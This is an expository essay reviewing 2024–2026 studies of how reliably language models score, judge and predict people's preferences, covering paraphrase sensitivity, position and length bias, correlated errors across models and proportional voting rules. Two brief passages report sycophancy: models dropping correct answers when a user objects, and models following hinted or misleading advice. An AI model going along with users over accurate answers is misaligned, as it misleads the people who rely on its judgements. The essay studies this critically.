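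On mathematics problems, ordinary code that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as those from a language model judge. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) proposes another correction, which scores each option by its most probable paraphrase so that an option doesn't lose because of its phrasing. The correction has to cover every option, since paraphrasing only the right answer raised scores by 5 to 9 points.

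Better scoring helps people who compare models, but an oracle includes both the model and the code that reads its replies. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, gave five small models 150 queries with five rewritten versions of each. When the original query asked for a bare label or a single choice, only about 22% of the replies to the rewritten versions contained the correct label anywhere. Many of the others were conversational prose, some of which may have been right in meaning. A program that accepts only "yes" or "no" cannot use such replies.

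PROSE calculates its score from the probabilities of six digits, much as the methods Hua and colleagues criticise use the probabilities of options. If a new wording led GPT-4o to begin its reply with a word instead of a digit, PROSE would calculate the score from the small probabilities left for the digits. The change in the score would then be an artefact of the scoring, but the reviewer would still get the wrong statement.

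A prompt's layout can also make the reply itself worse. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave models 40 or 80 instructions at once, as plain text, as prose or in a table. For most models, layout changed the instruction-following score by less than about 2.5 points. Gemini Flash scored 10 to 18 points lower with prose or tables than with plain text. Its visible reply often contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like an internal check of the instructions, so more lenient scoring would not have helped.

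### Steady averages and changing answers

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to write several paraphrases of each question. Two automatic checks removed paraphrases that seemed to change the meaning. Thirteen models then answered every version at settings meant to make replies repeatable. The scoring allowed for different phrasing. Factual answers were graded as right, wrong or not attempted, and 0.25 and 1/4 counted as the same number.

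The table shows GPT-4o's results in percent. The vote takes the most common outcome across all wordings of a question.

| Benchmark | Right, original wording | Right, vote over wordings | Original and vote differ | Wordings disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 19.8 | 16.3 | 19.1 | 33.8 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56.6 | 56.3 | 16.4 | 28.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0 | 93.2 | 2.9 | 16.4 |
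| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 79.2 | 79.2 | 9.7 | 11.8 |

Rewording changed accuracy on TruthfulQA by only 0.3 points, but it changed the outcome on one question in six. Faghih and colleagues explain that a model gains about as many correct answers through rewording as it loses. Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were usually more consistent, but neither scale nor reasoning removed the problem.

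Hua and colleagues' own data show the same pattern. They had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions overall, the answers were either all right or all wrong. The figure was 86% on the school science questions, where the model was Gemma-2 and its average accuracy had hardly moved. It was 52% on the graduate-level science questions.

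Hua and colleagues take the 73% as evidence that templates have minimal impact. That reading is reasonable for ranking models, but the 73% also means that the template affected whether the model was right on about a quarter of the questions. Scoring therefore explains most of the variation in average accuracy, but it doesn't explain much of the variation in individual answers, which an oracle's users depend on.

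### Whether the meaning stayed the same

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on reworded versions of three benchmarks. One program replaced words with synonyms, and another changed only the grammar, for example by turning an active sentence into a passive one. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average and grammatical changes by 1.6. On 135 open-ended clinical questions, synonyms lowered scores by an average of 1.25 points out of 50 and grammatical changes by 0.54.

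Kostić and colleagues used several measures to score their third benchmark, SQuAD, in which models find answers in a passage. Synonyms lowered the models' scores by an average of about 4.2 points when answers had to match exactly, but by only 1.8 points on a measure of similarity in meaning. The second drop is smaller in part because that measure gives some points for answers that are only partly right.

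The large loss on MMLU has a different weakness as evidence. In an example from Kostić and colleagues, the right answer to a question about Abraham Maslow changes from "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his famous theory, to "Ladder of necessities". A student who knew the theory might well hesitate over the new answer, so the rewording also made the question harder.

Spoiled questions could also explain the puzzling result that larger models lost more on MMLU. A model that knows the answers loses more accuracy on spoiled questions than one that is already guessing. If synonyms had made 16% of the questions unanswerable and models guessed among four options on those, a model that scored 86% would fall by about 10 points and one that scored 39% by about 2. The observed losses for two such models were 9.7 and 2.7 points. Real sensitivity to wording could produce similar losses, but the 1.6 points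 from grammatical changes are a safer estimate of that sensitivity.

Even paraphrases written by hand can change a prompt's meaning. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested whether models abandon an answer when a user objects to it. One version of the objection led to abandonment in 0.9% of cases, and three others, which dropped an explicit request to reconsider, did so in 25% to 30%. When one of the three told the model that its friends disagreed, models replied that they had no friends. The original scoring counted such replies as abandoning the answer, so both the wording and the scoring were flawed.

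With more careful paraphrases, the effect can disappear from the averages. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) examines how models choose between a person or animal and something else of value, such as a dog in a waterproof coat and an unframed watercolour, both out in the rain. Across 262 checked paraphrases, none of four models showed a statistically reliable change in how often it put the person or animal first. This is again an average, so individual choices may have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out.

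People do not always agree on what counts as the same question. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), human annotators accepted between 33% and 92% of machine-written paraphrases, depending on the kind of change and the model that wrote them. For Faghih and colleagues' paraphrases, annotators agreed that 92% to 98% of about 1,250 pairs asked exactly the same thing. The few bad pairs may still matter. On GSM8K, GPT-4o's average accuracy over all wordings was 4.9 points lower than on the original, while the accuracy of the answer chosen by vote was only 0.8 points lower. A few flawed paraphrases would produce this pattern, since they lower the average but rarely change the result of a vote.

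People's answers also depend on wording. In the 1940s, pollsters found that far more Americans opposed allowing public speeches against democracy than supported forbidding them. An ideal oracle for PROSE would therefore change its score exactly when the reviewer would change her rating. None of these studies can show how close a model comes to this ideal, because their annotators compared questions or marked answers but did not answer the reworded questions themselves.

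### Separating wording from chance

Two answers can also differ because replies vary from run to run. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, whatever the wording. Two calls will give one right and one wrong answer 18% of the time, and six calls will give a mix of right and wrong answers 47% of the time. A researcher who sent six wordings once each could mistake this variation for strong sensitivity to wording.

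Faghih and colleagues tried to prevent run-to-run variation by making the models choose the most likely token every time. But closed services can give different replies even at that setting, and they did not measure how often GPT-4o's outcome changed when the prompt stayed the same. Some of the disagreement in the table may therefore be run-to-run variation.

To separate the causes, a researcher can send several wordings of each item, each more than once, and split every score into parts:

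score = overall mean + item + wording + (item × wording) + rerun

In this invented example, a model scores one statement for three reviewers (the items), using two wordings and two runs of each. The item part of the variation in scores reflects real differences, such as one reviewer liking the pill more than another. The wording part is a shift that affects all reviewers equally, and the item × wording part is a shift that depends on the reviewer. The rerun part is whatever changes when the prompt stays the same.

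| Reviewer | First wording | Second wording | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5.2, 4.8 | 3.2, 2.8 | 4 |
| Beth | 2.2, 1.8 | 4.2, 3.8 | 3 |
| Carol | 5.2, 4.8 | 5.2, 4.8 | 5 |
| Mean | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The variance of each part is the average of its squared deviations:

- The reviewers' means are 0, 1 and 1 away from the overall mean, which gives 2/3, or 0.67.
- Both wordings have a mean of 4, which gives 0.
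- Anna's and Beth's scores move by 1 in opposite directions from their own means, while Carol's do not move. The average over the six combinations is 4/6, or 0.67.
- Each run is 0.2 away from the mean of its pair, which gives 0.04.

The parts add up to 1.37, the variance of all 12 scores. Half of that variance arises because the wording affects Anna and Beth differently. Comparing only the averages of the two wordings would show no sensitivity, and rerunning only the first wording would suggest that the scores were accurate to within about 0.2. In real data, rerun noise also makes the wordings look more different than they are, so the researcher has to estimate its contribution and subtract it.

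In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) at the company Unusual measured how much models' product recommendations changed when a prompt was rerun and when it was reworded. They asked models from OpenAI and Anthropic to recommend products such as customer relationship management (CRM) software. To compare two lists of recommended brands, they divided the number of brands on both lists by the number of different brands across the two lists. Reruns of the same prompt scored 0.50 to 0.61. Cosmetic rewordings, such as "top CRM" for "best CRM", scored 0.288 (95% confidence interval 0.215 to 0.361).

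If each list has ten brands, two runs of the same prompt share about seven, and two wordings share between four and five. Rerunning a prompt therefore replaces two or three brands, and rewording it replaces another two or three. Rewording changed the lists about as much as switching between an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model with the same prompt, which scored 0.33. Longer reasoning changed the results by at most 0.05.

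Strict marking cannot explain this gap, because Jack and colleagues extracted the brands the same way for both comparisons. Other things might explain part of it. They measured reruns on 50 prompts and rewordings on a separate set based on about 20. The models also searched the web, so a small change of wording could bring up different pages. And some rewordings were not purely cosmetic. "Recommend a CRM" seems to ask for one product, while "what are the best CRMs?" asks for several, and a list of one brand can score at most 0.2 against a list of five. The experiment shows that products built on language models are sensitive to wording, but the models themselves are probably less sensitive than the results suggest.

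### A proposed mechanism

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account of why two wordings lead to different answers:

1. The model converts a prompt into a long list of numbers, and each layer of the network updates them. After the last layer, the numbers determine the probability of every possible next token.
2. Two wordings produce two lists, *h*₀ and *h*₁. Their difference is Δ*h* = *h*₁ − *h*₀.
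3. The gradient *g* measures how much the log probability of the right answer responds to a small change in each number. If Δ*h* is small, the log probability changes by roughly *g* · Δ*h*, which multiplies each change by its effect and adds up the results.
4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this sum cannot exceed the length of *g* times the length of Δ*h*.

If either length is close enough to zero, the two wordings must give the right answer nearly the same probability. But if *g* has length 0.01 and Δ*h* has length 70, the log probability could still change by up to 0.7, enough to double or halve the probability. A right answer with a probability of 0.3 could rise to 0.6 or fall to 0.15.

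Liu and Chu measured these lengths in 11 open models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 templates with the same meaning. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between two wordings grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but the product of distance and gradient still grew. In an image classifier they trained for comparison, pictures of the same kind moved closer together through most of the layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models do not group prompts with the same meaning, and so have to learn each wording separately.

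The inequality shows how wording can matter, but it gives only an upper limit, and the answers need not differ even when that limit is high. The approximation in step 3 is also doubtful for a distance as large as 70. The contrast with the image classifier is weaker than it looks, because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's lists to length 1 before comparing them. Two such lists can be at most 2 apart, so the language model's distances are evidently on a different scale and may have grown partly because the numbers in the lists became larger.

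Liu and Chu also forced the two lists to be equal at a chosen layer, and the sensitivity fell. This confirms that the difference passes through those numbers, but the result was expected, since the later layers work from them. More persuasively, within each family of models, those with a higher average limit also scored higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity.

In the experiments, typing errors changed the lists more than stray spaces or punctuation did, and synonyms changed them least. In nearly all the models, the template explained more of the variation in the next token's raw score than the question did. But the template can raise or lower the scores of all the options together, so this does not mean that it decides the answer. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat these measurements on GPT-4o, because they require the model's internal numbers.

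### What a user who sees only text can do

A user can send several wordings and average the scores. If the variances in the example were typical, averaging four runs of one wording would reduce the rerun variance from 0.04 to 0.01 but leave the 0.67 from wording unchanged. With the same number of calls, running each of four randomly chosen wordings once would reduce the total variance from 0.71 to about 0.18. New wordings are therefore generally a better use of extra calls than reruns.

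To make the answers more varied, new wordings of a prompt need to use different words. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measured the variety of four open models' answers to open-ended survey questions. Pooling answers to paraphrased prompts raised the entropy of the answers by 0.98 on average, which is equivalent to having about 2.7 times as many equally common answers. Cosmetic changes to the same prompt raised it by only 0.01. More variety is useful in a pool of candidate statements, but it does not make a score more accurate.

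Voting over several wordings has a modest effect on right-or-wrong questions. On GSM8K, GPT-4o averaged 89.2% accuracy with a single wording and reached 93.2% with voting, but the original wording alone scored 94.0%. On SimpleQA, voting scored 1.1 points lower than the average wording. Voting protects a user against an unlucky choice of wording, but someone who already has a good prompt may gain nothing from it.

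Faghih and colleagues also had models paraphrase a question before answering it. Six of seven models then gave more right answers to SimpleQA questions, which the researchers describe as an improvement. But GPT-3.5's right answers rose only from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it declined far fewer questions. GPT-4o, the exception, gave fewer right answers (18.4% instead of 20.9%), but its wrong answers fell further, from 25.5% to 18.9%. GPT-4o's result is arguably the better one for an oracle that can decline, since 49% of the answers it gave were right, up from 45%.

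Another remedy is to restrict the reply to a fixed set of answers, as Lall and colleagues did with "yes" and "no". This prevents the drift into prose that Liu and Meng found, but it can change which answer the model gives. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) found that just asking for a structured format narrowed the range of answers to questions with no wrong answer. Researchers disagree about whether such formats also lower accuracy on reasoning tasks, or whether the reported losses came from badly designed prompts and parsers. A fixed format seems safer for a short judgement like PROSE's than for a generative query.

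Users can also report the spread instead of a single figure. Sclar and colleagues' program, FormatSpread, uses half its budget to search for the best format and half to search for the worst, and gives more trials to formats that look promising for each search. With GPT-3.5 it covered 320 formats for less than $10 per task on average. Jack and colleagues mention PromptEval, which needs fewer evaluations. It estimated the range of accuracy across 100 templates with about as many evaluations as testing two would take. Both methods describe accuracy over many questions, so if a resident disputes her score, the council would have to send several wordings of her own query and publish the range.

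Pooling does not show which wording is right. Anna's two scores in the example average 4. If she would rate the statement 5 herself, the first wording was accurate, and if she would rate it 3, the second was, so the average is worse than one of the wordings in either case. The scores would be the same, so further analysis of them cannot show which wording was accurate. The council would have to ask Anna, or collect ratings from enough people to find the most accurate wording.

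## Do biases and shared mistakes cancel out?

Suppose Anna would rate a statement 4, while GPT-4o's scores for it vary from run to run around an average of 4.5. Averaging a hundred of these scores gives a precise estimate of 4.5, which is still 0.5 above Anna's rating. Repeated sampling, voting and rewording the prompt reduce only the errors that differ between answers, so they help less when more of the model's error stays the same.

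### What averaging removes

The error in a score consists of a bias *b*, which is the same every time, and a varying part with a typical size (standard deviation) *s*. If the varying parts are independent, the typical error of an average of *n* scores is

√(*b*² + *s*²/*n*)

With a bias of 0.5 and a spread of 1.0, a single score is typically off by 1.12 and the average of 100 scores by 0.51. Averaging more scores cannot bring the typical error below 0.5.

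Errors can also be correlated, which means that when one answer is too high, the others tend to be too high as well. This happens, for example, when several models misread the same reviewer. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, then *n* answers are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, forty answers are worth about three.

| Number of answers | Typical error (bias 0.5, spread 1.0) | Worth in independent answers (ρ = 0.3) |
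|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 0.52 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 3.3 |
| No limit | 0.50 | 3.3 |

A constant bias is easy to correct once someone has measured it. If every score is half a level too high, the program can subtract half a level. But subtracting a constant can't correct both scores when several models all score Anna too high and Beth too low.

### Positions and labels

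A model choosing between options may favour one because of its position in the list or its label. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) gave models four meaningless labels (ZK, MP, RV and QT) in changing orders and asked for an arbitrary choice. One version of Cohere's Command chose RV in 47 of 48 usable replies, regardless of its position. Grok 3 chose the first label all 50 times. Across 59 model versions, choices were uneven in 743 of 1,053 tests of labels.

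Such habits are harmless when any choice will do, but they can also affect questions with right answers. GPT-4o got 39 of 50 reasoning questions right both before and after Satla and Nagaraj changed the option labels. But eleven of its answers changed, including five that went from right to wrong and five that went from wrong to right. Repeating the original prompt changed four answers, so some of this was run-to-run variation. Satla and Nagaraj also picked this example after seeing the results.

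Their wider figures vary by group of models. In two groups queried at temperature 0, new labels changed about 7 and 12 more answers per hundred than repeating the question did. In a third group of 13 versions, queried without a temperature setting, the difference was less than one answer per hundred. Many newer reasoning models reject that setting, so this group may be mostly such models, and the bias may be fading on questions with a clear answer.

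The effect of order is much larger when a model compares similar texts. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian. Four models then judged the summaries in pairs, once in each order. A judge contradicts itself if it picks the summary shown first both times, or the one shown second both times. This happened for 24% of pairs with the most consistent judge, GPT-OSS-120b, and for 53% with DeepSeek-V3.1. Choosing at random would produce contradictions 50% of the time.

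More recent models have the same problem. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had models compare chatbot answers containing advertisements. Swapping the order of the two answers changed GPT-5.4's verdict 13% to 52% of the time, depending on which quality it was judging.

The direction of the preference is hard to predict, so an engineer can't look up the bias and subtract it. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and prompt layout that Zarei and colleagues tested, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first summary when the article came before them and the second when it came after. GPT-4o-mini strongly favoured the second text in *BayesJudge* (2026) but the first in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). The bias on yes-or-no questions is no more predictable. Lall and colleagues found a lean towards "yes", while *RBCorr* (2026) found a moderate lean towards "no" in all the models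 it tested.

Position seems to matter most when the model is unsure. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes a study of four commercial models in which position bias was detectable only on tests where accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. Zarei and colleagues similarly suggest that judges rely on position when they detect little difference in quality. Their evidence is indirect, because the pairs on which judges contradicted themselves were hardly more alike than the others.

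PROSE's discriminative query shows GPT-4o one statement at a time, so no statement can benefit from being listed before or after another. But the prompt always lists the scale from 6 down to 1, and *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of the scoring criteria also matters. Even for the least biased judge in that study, balancing the order changed which candidate ranked first in 21% to 38% of cases. PROSE's generative query lists the comments of about ten people. Zarei and colleagues cite earlier work in which models used information best when it was at the beginning or end of a prompt, so people in the middle of the list may have less influence on the statement.

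### Swapping the order

Asking in both orders removes position bias because the bias favors each option once. Suppose summary A is better than summary B by 0.2 points, and the judge adds 0.5 to whichever comes first. A leads by 0.7 when A is first, and B leads by 0.3 when B is first. Averaged over both orders, A leads by 0.2, which is correct. If the judge returns only verdicts, each summary wins once and the program has to record a tie.

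The program should swap the texts but leave the labels in place, so that each text appears once as "A" and once as "B". This removes label bias as well as position bias. If the labels move with the texts, a judge biased towards "A" will favour the same text in both orders.

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, multiplied the probabilities that GPT-3.5 gave each option in the original and reversed orders. This raised its accuracy on six multiple-choice tests by one to five percentage points. With more than two options, a program can rotate the list so that each option appears once in every position. The method in *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) averages over all these rotations. It reduced the share of answers that changed with the order from 33% to 14% on one task and 18% on another, but with 20 options it needed 20 passes through the model.

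According to *GYROval* (2026), reordering is the only workable remedy for order bias in hosted models that return only text. Telling the model that the order is random or having it reason step by step doesn't eliminate the bias. Zarei and colleagues instead let judges answer "Equal" and had them assess the summaries on each criterion before choosing. Together, these changes reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65% for every judge and layout. A sorting program that used such a judge would need a rule for ties.

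### Length and authorship

Swapping the order of two texts cannot correct a preference for long texts, because the longer text is longer in either position. In Zarei and colleagues' experiment, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. Part of this preference may be justified, since a longer summary can contain more of the article. Zarei and colleagues then had the models rewrite each summary until it was about a tenth of its article's length. The longer summary still won 57% of the time, although winners were only about one word longer than losers on average.

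PROSE had the opposite problem, because GPT-4o gave short, generic statements high scores. The two findings are compatible. When a judge compares summaries, extra detail looks like quality, but when it estimates whether a person would agree, each extra detail is something the person might reject. PROSE offsets GPT-4o's preference for vague statements with its second score, which measures how specific a statement is to the person:

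final score = agreement − *c* × (6 − specificity)/5

The designers set *c* to 1. Suppose the nausea reviewer gets an agreement score of 5 for both "This pill works" and the statement about side effects settling down. If the first statement gets a specificity score of 1 and the second gets 4, their final scores are 4 and 4.6. More draws of the agreement score alone would have left the two statements tied.

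The size of this correction, *c*, is chosen rather than measured, and Boehmer and colleagues present it as a setting that lets users decide how much detail they want. The correction may also introduce its own bias. A 20-word statement cannot cover a review that makes ten separate points, so someone who wrote at length will lose almost a full level on every statement, while someone who made a single point may lose nothing. PROSE requires the same score from everybody, so people who wrote long reviews would tend to get their statements later, after the required score has dropped.

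Judges may also favour their own writing. Satla and Nagaraj had 40 model versions rate the same answer under different author labels. On average, they rated it 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's. In a matched test, all 34 model versions corrected every wrong answer under either label. Zarei and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120b judge a set of summaries that included its own, without telling it which those were, and found no overall preference for them.

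This bias matters little for the comparison between PROSE and the other methods. GPT-4o scored statements it had written itself, but it had written the statements for all five methods, so a preference for its own text would raise all of their scores and would not explain PROSE's lead.

### Going along with a hint

Language models also tend to agree with the user, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Even when a program sends the prompt, its wording can reveal which answer the programmer expects. For example, the prompt "Most residents support the bus lane. How far would this resident agree?" hints that the resident should agree.

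Satla and Nagaraj tested something close to this by giving models advice about a route to a goal on a map. On two small maps, models reached the goal 78.8% of the time with helpful advice and 3.8% of the time with misleading advice. The models could not always see where the rewards were, so following advice was often reasonable. On 96 other maps, some models saw the full map with all the rewards, so they did not need advice. Misleading advice still lowered success by 19 percentage points for Cohere's Command A and 14 for GPT-4.1-mini, compared with no advice.

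If every prompt contains the hint, it biases every draw in the same direction. The programmer can remove the hint, or also send the query with the opposite hint and check whether the answer changes.

### Can a model stand in for a person?

PROSE uses GPT-4o's prediction in place of a person's own rating. The most favourable recent evidence for doing so comes from *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026). The economists showed 2,907 Americans pairs of invented life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories varied in income, age at death and hardship at work, among other things. GPT-5.4 received the same pairs before any of the human results were public.

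Two people who saw the same pair chose the same story 61% of the time. GPT-5.4's choice matched a given person's about 66% of the time, or 68% when it reasoned first, so it predicted a person's preference better than another person's choice did.

GPT-5.4's advantage has two sources. First, it is more consistent than people. When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, they repeated their choice only 74% of the time, while GPT-5.4 repeated its choice about 92% of the time. Second, people differ in what they want, and GPT-5.4 mostly chose as the majority would. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that, after allowing for inconsistency, it picked the majority's favourite in 86% of pairs without reasoning and 92% with it, although the margins of error are wide.

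This ability is useful for learning what most people prefer, but PROSE needs to know what each person prefers. In the average pair, about 20% of people truly preferred the less popular story, and a model that always sides with the majority would be wrong about all of them in every draw. Abdel Haq and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 each person's age, gender and family situation, and then added the person's answers to eight questions about attitudes. Neither noticeably improved the results. PROSE may do better because it has the person's own words on the topic, which are more informative than age.

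The study also shows that randomising the order of options can limit a bias's effect on an average without removing it from single answers. People slightly favoured the story they saw first. GPT-5.4, answering without reasoning, favoured the second story about five times as strongly as people favoured the first. Because the order was random, this bias hardly affected the study's estimates of what people value, but it could have decided many of the individual choices.

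The sceptical evidence comes from Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in the result. In *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2025) wrote a short description of each of 1,500 survey respondents and had models answer in that person's place. In the company's first test, the models' estimate of Donald Trump's approval rating was about 4 points off nationally, but the average error for subgroups was more than 10 points. The models also did badly on questions that pollsters rarely ask.

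In a second test, the researchers tried to improve the predictions by adding each person's voting record and opinion of Trump's tariffs, telling the model to reason step by step, and switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The best version predicted voting intentions for Congress to within one point, but it was the worst of the four at predicting Trump's approval rating. On whether to deport undocumented immigrants or offer them legal status, GPT-5 was 11.3 points off even with all the extra information. If errors about individuals were independent and leaned neither way, they would almost cancel over 1,500 people, so an 11-point error has to come mostly from bias.

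The two studies can both be right, because a model can correctly predict which of two options most people prefer and still be wrong about the size of the majority. Choosing between a long, prosperous life and a short, hard one also divides people less than immigration does. Morris and colleagues found that information about a person's attitudes made the model's answers match that person's more often, but did not correct the totals. They also discuss an experiment by Park and co-authors, who gave models the transcripts of two-hour interviews with about 1,000 people. The interviews improved predictions of answers to a general social survey, but did not significantly improve predictions for personality questions or economic games. A drug review is much shorter than a two-hour interview, but it is about the topic in question.

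Errors are also larger for some groups than for others. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) had six language models, including GPT-4o mini, vote in place of real voters. In US presidential elections, the models' choices matched the voters' about 85% of the time. Predictions were more accurate for voters with a left-wing profile and less accurate for white voters. In a Swiss town's vote on local projects, predictions tended to be worse for people who wanted to support the elderly. The analysis links these traits to errors but does not establish the cause. Whatever the cause, if a model misjudges a group in the same way each time, repeating the query will not correct the error.

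### Different models, same mistakes

Asking models from several companies would help if each company's model made its own mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examined how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random picks among the three wrong answers would match a third of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models and more options per question, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

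Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Perhaps the questions that strong models still get wrong mostly have one very tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key. Either way, better models do not make voting across companies more useful.

Open-ended writing is similar across models too. Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that different models' replies to creative tasks resemble one another much more than different people's do. Adding a second company's model to PROSE's pool of candidates may therefore bring less variety than expected.

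*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula for correlated answers to a panel of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli counted the majority's label as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

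The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two similar tests, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 91% of the time.

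Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings. Kohli deliberately included many items on which the hundred people disagreed, so a panel that sided with a large minority counted as wrong. This is still a problem for a system like PROSE, because a panel that always sides with the same part of the public is biased against the rest.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why choosing a checker from another company achieves so little. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, they both accept the same false claim at a rate of

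*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this only to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving each model's error rate to 10% reduces it to 4.2%, so accuracy matters more than variety in this example.

Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open-weight models, reading each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method of reading the activations, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

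They also offer a way to detect some shared errors without human labels. The user asks two models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models answer yes to both claims, they must share a mistake. The sorting program could do the same by asking whether complaint A is more urgent than B and then whether B is more urgent than A. The check gives only a lower limit on shared errors, because it misses cases where both models consistently put A and B in the wrong order.

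No vote can produce the right answer if every model is wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured how often this happens with 67 models from 21 providers. They all failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. That is surprisingly many for such a large group. Some of the 17 may be due to errors in the automatic marking, which can make every model look wrong at once, and Chen had already replaced one marking program that misread long replies. On 12.7% of graduate-level science questions without multiple-choice options, all the models in that test failed.

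Chen found that when the models were equally good, a mixed group with less correlated errors beat repeated draws from a single model. But the models are seldom equally good, and combining them rarely beat the best one.

A mixed panel can reduce biases that differ between models. In *BayesJudge*, Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second text and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no preference, so a panel of both would favour the second text less than Claude alone. Mixing models would do little to reduce a preference for longer texts, which all four of Zarei and colleagues' judges had. Someone who can afford only one extra model should probably choose the most accurate one, whichever company it comes from.

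### Voting rules that absorb wrong ballots

A program that can't remove a bias may still be able to limit the damage. Majumdar and colleagues compared ways of counting votes when language models fill in the ballots, simulating more than 50,000 voters in 363 elections. An earlier version of the study used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, covered 306 elections and reached the same main conclusion.

The most informative case is a 2023 vote in Aarau, Switzerland, on which local projects the town should fund. The usual "greedy" method funds projects in order of votes, from most to fewest, until the money runs out. The method of equal shares splits the budget equally among voters and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it from their shares.

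Suppose 100 voters share a budget of 10,000 francs, so each controls 100 francs. If a model misreads ten voters, at most 1,000 francs of support goes to projects they don't want. Under the greedy method, the same ten misread ballots could decide whether an 8,000-franc project wins a close race.

In Aarau, the models' individual ballots matched the voters' own by only 5.7% on a scale based on head-to-head comparisons between projects. The winning projects matched much better, by an average of 69.9% under equal shares and another proportional method. This was 31.6% higher than under the greedy method. Proportional methods fund more projects, which makes a match easier, but equal shares was still 22.8% ahead when the researchers compared equal numbers of winners.

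Part of this stability comes from the voting rule rather than the quality of the models' ballots. Cheap projects need few supporters under equal shares, so they tend to win regardless of who votes. In Aarau, 84% of the winners stayed the same even when 80% of the voters were absent. Since the rule gives nearly the same result without most of the ballots, it will also do so when many ballots are wrong.

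Proportional counting works best against scattered errors and misreadings that affect only a few people. It does not remove a bias that affects many ballots in the same way. If a model underestimates how many people want to support the elderly, equal shares uses the incorrect ballots and spends the overlooked supporters' shares of the budget on other projects.

PROSE similarly divides its word limit among people. If GPT-4o misreads ten of 80 reviewers, they may lose the 20 words meant to represent them, but most of the remaining 140 words can still go to the other 70 reviewers. If it misreads all 80 in the same direction, proportional counting does not protect them.
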